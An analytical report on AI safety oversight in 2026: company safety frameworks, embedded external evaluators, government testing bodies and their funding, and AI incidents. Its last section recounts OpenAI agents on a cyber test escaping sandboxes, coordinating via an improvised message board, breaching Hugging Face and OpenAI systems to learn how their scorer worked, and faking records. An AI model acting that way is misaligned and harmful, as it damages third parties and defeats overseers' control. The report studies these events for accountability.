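Most leading companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. The scale is also demanding, since nearly half of the available points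 are for things that no company had fully committed to.

The frameworks give outsiders little they can check. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity. Companies often write only that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development, so a company that considers a pause and decides against it has still kept its promise.

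Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written policies, and a careful company can have a vague one. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A California law could give companies a reason to promise less. Large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that ambiguity also preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

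### Companies that measure themselves

Outsiders rely most on companies' own measurements when judging how far AI is automating AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is largely true, but it leaves outsiders with claims they can't test. For example, OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but only OpenAI has the data to show how much progress it has made.

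Self-reports from inside a company can also be misleading. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose AI speeds up half of the research process twelvefold and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, as it was. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

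1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

In this example, the staff's answer of 12 and METR's estimate of 1.9 would both be about right, but a reader who saw only the staff's answer would badly misjudge Anthropic's pace.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the evidence was not public, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey that METR criticised. As an outside reviewer, METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

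METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. The lack of public reports is evidence only after a model's release, because outsiders can't report on a model that only Anthropic's staff use.

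Companies also decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic did not confirm or deny this at the time. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

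### Why do companies keep secrets?

Some secrecy protects the public. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. Every outsider with access is also another target for hackers, and an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would be a tempting one. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes that no sensitive information got out.

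Competition is the other main reason, and it's hard to separate from safety. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he defended the redactions, arguing that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

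McCandlish's second argument is good if METR is right to worry about acceleration, but it is also convenient for a company that was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't see what Anthropic removed, so they can't judge which passages would have helped rivals and which would merely have embarrassed the company.

### The case for letting outsiders in

For a long time, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every copy in use. Because models can recognise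 tests, evaluators also need to see how a model behaved when nobody was testing it.

Apollo, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, uses the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as its main example. The problem arose long before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo is not neutral, since wider access would mean more work for organisations like it. But its argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and Anthropic now makes much the same one.

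Companies can give outsiders wider access without publishing their secrets, because an evaluator can see confidential evidence and publish only its conclusions. But the public then has to trust the evaluator, so it matters who chooses the evaluator and who decides what it may write.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

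As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible.

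### Who got in at Anthropic?

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is a strange choice for an independent evaluator. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

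The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

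Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is on the third tier, which has similar publishing rights and much wider access. SecureBio is reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report on the lowest tier, so it would need Anthropic's approval to publish a negative finding.

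METR's report on acceleration came from work that Anthropic and METR had started earlier in the year, before the September promise. McCandlish describes that work as separate from the promise.

### Who got in at OpenAI?

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

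On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). The table compares the terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks | Six people, employee-like | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
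| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review biological and chemical risks | Narrow | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Look for attempts by models to undermine safeguards | Six people for four months; agreed models and claims | Own conclusions, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
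| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | Released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' inner workings during training | Researchers inside OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

These assessors will see things that outsiders normally can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources OpenAI may share, depending on the task. But this is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but makes the same criticism, and adds that Goodfire's role looks much like contract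 work.

The limits on talking to staff may matter most. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had fired people who say they had talked to evaluators. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

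Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps to that agreement, because a document can be both confidential and embarrassing.

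Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's management will see them.

The best feature of these agreements is that evaluators can describe the limits of their own evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the project. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo heard from an employee, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers of its report will know which withheld documents Transluce thought were worth requesting, though not what they contained.

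## Do governments and safety organisations have the people and money to keep up?

Britain probably has enough people and money to test the most important models, but its testers depend on companies' cooperation. The European Union can force companies to cooperate but has fewer specialists. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less than Britain, and in 2026 its testers had little say in the government's biggest decisions about AI. Outside government, a few small teams do much of the independent testing.

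### Three public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). That is about one a month since it opened in late 2023, enough to cover the major releases but not every version of every model.

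The institute has no power to demand access to models, but companies usually grant it. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period this covers. If spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

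The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on national security. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as some of the best technical talent in Washington, but says the UK institute has more than three times as many people.

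The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but many do other work, such as promoting AI in health care. Just over 40 are in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

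The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers than the other two. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, it can test a model itself and request access to the model, including its source code. Companies that refuse face fines, which the OECD puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 3% would be $600 million.

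| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK institute's total | Over 140, of whom over 40 work in the safety unit |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Funded within the European Commission |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
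| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement | By legal demand if necessary |
| Publications | Trend reports, test results, software | Very few since June 2026 | Guidelines and codes of practice |

### How much money does CAISI need?

Sources disagree about CAISI's budget because some of it is borrowed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million, and a government technology fund lent another $10 million spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Transformer counts the loan and says the UK institute has almost six times as much money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) seems to leave the loan out and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The loan period ended in September 2026, so $10 million is probably the better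 figure now.

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration had given CAISI, mostly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and estimated how many people each would take. It compared its staffing figures with those of organisations such as the UK institute. It then assumed that each person would cost about $350,000 a year. This figure is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other employment costs.

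| Part of the estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |
| Total | $84 million |

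The last row includes 10% on top of salaries for overheads. Contracts then add 10% of the new total, and computing adds 8%. Working backwards gives the staff cost S:

S × 1.10 × 1.18 = $84 million, so S ≈ $65 million

At $350,000 each, that pays for about 185 people. It leaves just under $6 million a year for computing.

The estimate's second version is a smaller CAISI with a budget of $26 million, which would pay for roughly 57 people if the same percentages apply. It could run basic tests for the most serious risks but would have little time to work with industry or other countries. The administration has asked Congress for a similar amount, $27 million, for 2027. It prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which exceeded the UK institute's trends in cyber capabilities.

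The weakest assumption in the $84 million estimate is that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to build most of its tests early and then move the staff to other work. But four of the best-known AI tests lasted 18 months or less. If dangerous-capability tests become outdated as quickly, CAISI would have to keep rebuilding them, and $84 million might be too little. The estimate also assumes the same salary for all staff, which understates the cost of senior researchers but overstates the cost of administrators.

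Congress is unlikely to provide that much soon. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, but his bill to establish it in law provides $20 million. He withdrew an amendment for the higher figure because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer gives a different reason, a House rule that caps the amount at $20 million.

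### What happened to CAISI in 2026?

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director has since run CAISI in addition to his own job.

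CAISI's testing programme seemed to be growing in May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the three companies would supply versions with few or no guardrails, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. The same month, the Commerce Department deleted the description of these agreements from its website without explanation.

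On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies an important part of the work. Republican senator Budd (2026) summarises the order in a letter to two White House officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

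A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper cited unnamed sources. Budd's letter of 26 June asks the White House to let CAISI publish, but it refers only to "reports" of the instruction. The strongest confirmation came in November, when the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

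The pause wasn't complete, though. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. CAISI's earlier public evaluations included Chinese models from DeepSeek. Perhaps officials are more willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign models than those of American ones, but a single assessment is weak evidence for that.

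It makes sense to keep some cyber results secret, since a detailed report could help attackers. But outsiders already depend heavily on companies' own measurements, and CAISI was one of the few bodies that could check them and publish what it found.

### Having expertise and being consulted

CAISI played only a small part in that summer's biggest decisions. In June the government abruptly banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called "chaotic". The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a contest for influence over the president among senior officials, business leaders and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

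CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly knew what it could do. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But it was the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff who pushed the Commerce Department to work on reopening access. CAISI also played only a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

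A bigger budget probably wouldn't have changed this, because CAISI already had the relevant knowledge and the people making the decision did not have to use it. Some of their reasons may have been legitimate. Whether foreigners should be able to use an American model is partly a question about trade and diplomacy, which testers can't answer. But officials also needed to know how dangerous the model was, and that was exactly what CAISI could have told them. (Much of this comes from a single article, and the full discussions aren't public.)

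The UK institute has no more legal power than CAISI but seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer notes that in their documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have reported problems privately.

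Even an influential tester can't necessarily prevent harm, because a developer can release a model despite the tester's warnings. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds objects that the institute's work before release did not stop Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images.

Obernolte's bill would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, but would not oblige anyone to follow its advice. A more ambitious draft law would have CAISI license independent auditors. Developers would need a licensed auditor, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

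CAISI may become more influential without any new law. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring CAISI more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble noticing such interference while CAISI isn't publishing.

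### Why is it hard to hire experts?

Pay is the most obvious problem. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum, which NIST can do under special rules.

Many of the best candidates also come from the companies they would have to test. The UK institute's technical leaders previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI. These connections create a conflict of interest, especially if people expect to return to the industry. But a government that rejects anyone who has worked at a leading laboratory loses many of the people who know the models best. The White House apparently rejected Burns for having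 worked at Anthropic.

Classified work also makes hiring slower. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified tests, but people who work on the new classified ones will need security clearances, so a researcher can't join them as soon as an alarming model appears. If hiring and clearing someone takes six months, AI's time horizon could nearly triple before they start.

The EU's experience suggests that money alone does not fill posts quickly. When the AI Office had just over 125 staff, it planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160 if nobody left, but it later had just over 140.

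Several proposals would bring experts in for a limited time. Kratsios wants talented people to do "tours of duty" in government and then leave. The Institute for Progress suggests borrowing staff from other agencies and from outside government. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to fund large fellowship programmes at NIST with money from companies and charities.

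Fellowships bring in people with recent experience, which matters in a fast-changing field. But fellows who leave after a year or two take that experience with them, so CAISI would still need permanent staff to maintain its tests and remember why earlier ones failed. Funding from companies could also compromise the independence of a body that tests them.

Members of a reserve corps would instead keep their normal jobs and join the government in an emergency. The EU has something similar. In 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Panel members can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, and the office can appoint them to test a model. To be useful in a crisis, such experts need clearances, access to computing and conflict-of-interest rules in place beforehand.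 They also need officials who will call on them, which CAISI lacked in June.

### Can governments buy or borrow expertise?

Governments don't need to employ every expert they use. The Institute for Progress wants a much larger CAISI, but thinks much of the research on hidden backdoors in models can happen outside government. It also thinks companies are already good at testing general capabilities, so even the $84 million version would devote few staff to testing them. Tests involving nuclear or biological weapons would draw on specialists who already work in other departments.

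Staff numbers alone understate what government bodies can find out, because these bodies already commonly draw on outside expertise. CAISI has an agreement to share research and testing with the UK institute and another to collaborate with the non-profit OpenMined. The UK institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

A government still needs people who can tell whether the work it buys is good. A buyer without METR's expertise could easily have missed the weaknesses in Anthropic's February risk report. Companies can also withdraw voluntary help, or offer it on terms that limit what the public learns.

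Outside help is least reliable when governments need it quickly. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House quickly assembled a task force after the release of Mythos Preview, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later CISA, the agency that helps defend America's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. Anthropic and the UK institute had the expertise, but the American government had not arranged in advance for all the relevant agencies to use it.

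### How many people work on AI safety?

There is no official register of people who work on AI safety, and no agreed definition of who counts. The estimate of about 300 alignment researchers that Aschenbrenner used dates from early 2023, before the UK institute or the EU AI Office existed. The UK institute's technical staff and the EU office's safety unit now number at least 140 people, so the total is almost certainly much higher today. But these staff aren't directly comparable with the 300, because someone who tests whether a model can hack a company network is doing safety work without being an alignment researcher.

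A headcount can vary greatly depending on who is included, even within one organisation. Counting only the safety unit cuts the EU AI Office's total by more than two-thirds. A worldwide count has the same problem, because it could include or leave out safety teams at AI companies, academics who spend part of their time on the subject, and people who work on policy.

Detailed outside investigations rely on very few people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have only six people each. METR also works with several other organisations, so losing a few experienced staff could affect several of the world's main sources of information at once.

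The number of people needed for such investigations isn't very large, though. Suppose that a team of six needs 11 weeks to examine one company, and that the five developers with CAISI agreements each get two examinations a year. That takes

6 × 11 × 5 × 2 = 660 person-weeks

or about 14 people working full time. They would also need support staff and computing, and laboratory trials of biological risks would need many more people. Still, a shortage of evaluators doesn't fully explain why such investigations are so rare. Companies also have to let the evaluators in.

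Money for safety work comes from governments, charities and AI companies, though METR takes no payment from companies for its evaluations. One charitable funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which has reported on much of this subject. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $200 million a year in evaluation and related work, more than 13 times CAISI's 2026 budget even with the loan.

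Some public bodies also depend on companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is less of a conflict of interest than it would be for the AI Security Institute, because the lab's main job is to use AI to detect biological threats. But the lab's work could still suffer if the companies stopped providing the credits.

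### What do legislators and officials know?

No survey or test appears to have measured what legislators or officials know about current AI. One of the closest measures comes from the latest British civil service survey, in which 57% of staff at the science and technology department said AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. But someone can save time with a chatbot every day without knowing what the strongest models can do in biology or cybersecurity, especially if the public version blocks requests in those areas.

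The Institute for Progress says that American policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI, and that these tend to be general and "sanitized". It blames company secrecy and a shortage of government experts. The account is plausible, but the institute is campaigning for more experts, and its description doesn't show how much any particular policymaker knows.

Public statements aren't much better evidence. Obernolte and Kratsios discussed CAISI's hiring problems in some detail, and Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face in the same week that OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. Both men specialise in the subject, so they are a poor guide to the average legislator. A politician can also read out a well-informed question that staff wrote, or make a bad decision for political reasons despite understanding the model well.

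## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 noticed and reported?

In the best-documented incident of 2026, OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents had broken into another company, and the victim noticed first. In several other cases, months passed before the affected organisation or the public heard about the incident. OpenAI seems to have become faster at noticing such behaviour since then, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

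Dashes mark dates that are unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Apparently Anthropic | By 30 July | – | 30 July |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | – | – | – | September |
| OpenAI's agents access Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | By 16 November |
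| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Agents misbehave in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | July | The institute | – | – | About a week later |
| OpenAI's agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes | 20 September | – | Late September |

The Australian government reportedly heard about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. At the end of July, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's first breach was at least 91 days old when the company disclosed it. Anthropic then found a fourth case, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, so its first search had missed one.

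### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are computer environments meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could install software from a shared server and started using it to leave each other messages.

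OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network scanning. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

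The third chance came when the server went down late on 4 July because the agents had overloaded it. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, closed the weakness and reported it to the server's developer. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

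OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts, and people had investigated them. The investigators treated the problem as a server weakness, which they fixed, and paid too little attention to the models that kept looking for weaknesses. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

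### Nine days to find the source

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July, though it concerned an attack that played no part in the Hugging Face breach. In that attack, agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

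On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies had been investigating different parts of the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so nearly all of the delay was in noticing.

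Chance played a large part in this. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, that alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI already had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used them mainly on internal coding work rather than on training and test runs. It searched its old records only after the attack, and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the main model involved. Agents had also become more likely to share data with each other without permission.

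OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI judged this already knowing what to look for, and an alert had not been enough in June. A new rule about how staff respond is probably at least as important. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff are expected to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

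The incident on 20 September was an early test of the new system. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state of California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had cut its detection time from days to minutes, but still took about twice as long to stop the run as its two 30-minute targets combined would allow.

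### What could outside investigators find out?

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

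METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The usual explanation had been that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune (2026) reported this in late July, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same account. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. They attacked because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got an answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

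On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the message board. METR estimates that its final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Nobody could have read all of it. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If we assume one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need

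1,300 × 750,000 / 250 ≈ 3.9 million minutes

or about 32 years of full-time work. METR therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It caught these agents making several mistakes and could not rule out that they had misled it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained places where the original agents had faked the record of what they did, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

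OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR was to cover events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope. METR could establish what the agents did, but readers have to rely on OpenAI for why its staff didn't stop them. (The embedded evaluators who have since joined OpenAI have different terms.)

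### Britain's faster report

Agents similarly misbehaved in the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests in July. The institute published a report on these runs within about a week. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) says the agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute had some advantages. It was running the tests, so it already knew whose agents were responsible, and testers had just learned what to look for from the attack on Hugging Face. It also had less reason than a company to worry about lawsuits or customers. But its report shows that a tester can publish an account of an incident quickly when it is already watching its own runs.

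### Had experts warned about this?

Experts had warned about this kind of behaviour, though apparently not this particular attack. In a risk report of 19 May 2026, METR wrote that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By May, the UK institute had also reported that a model could complete long simulated attacks on company networks. Readers of both reports would have known that models could carry out such attacks and sometimes ignored their instructions.

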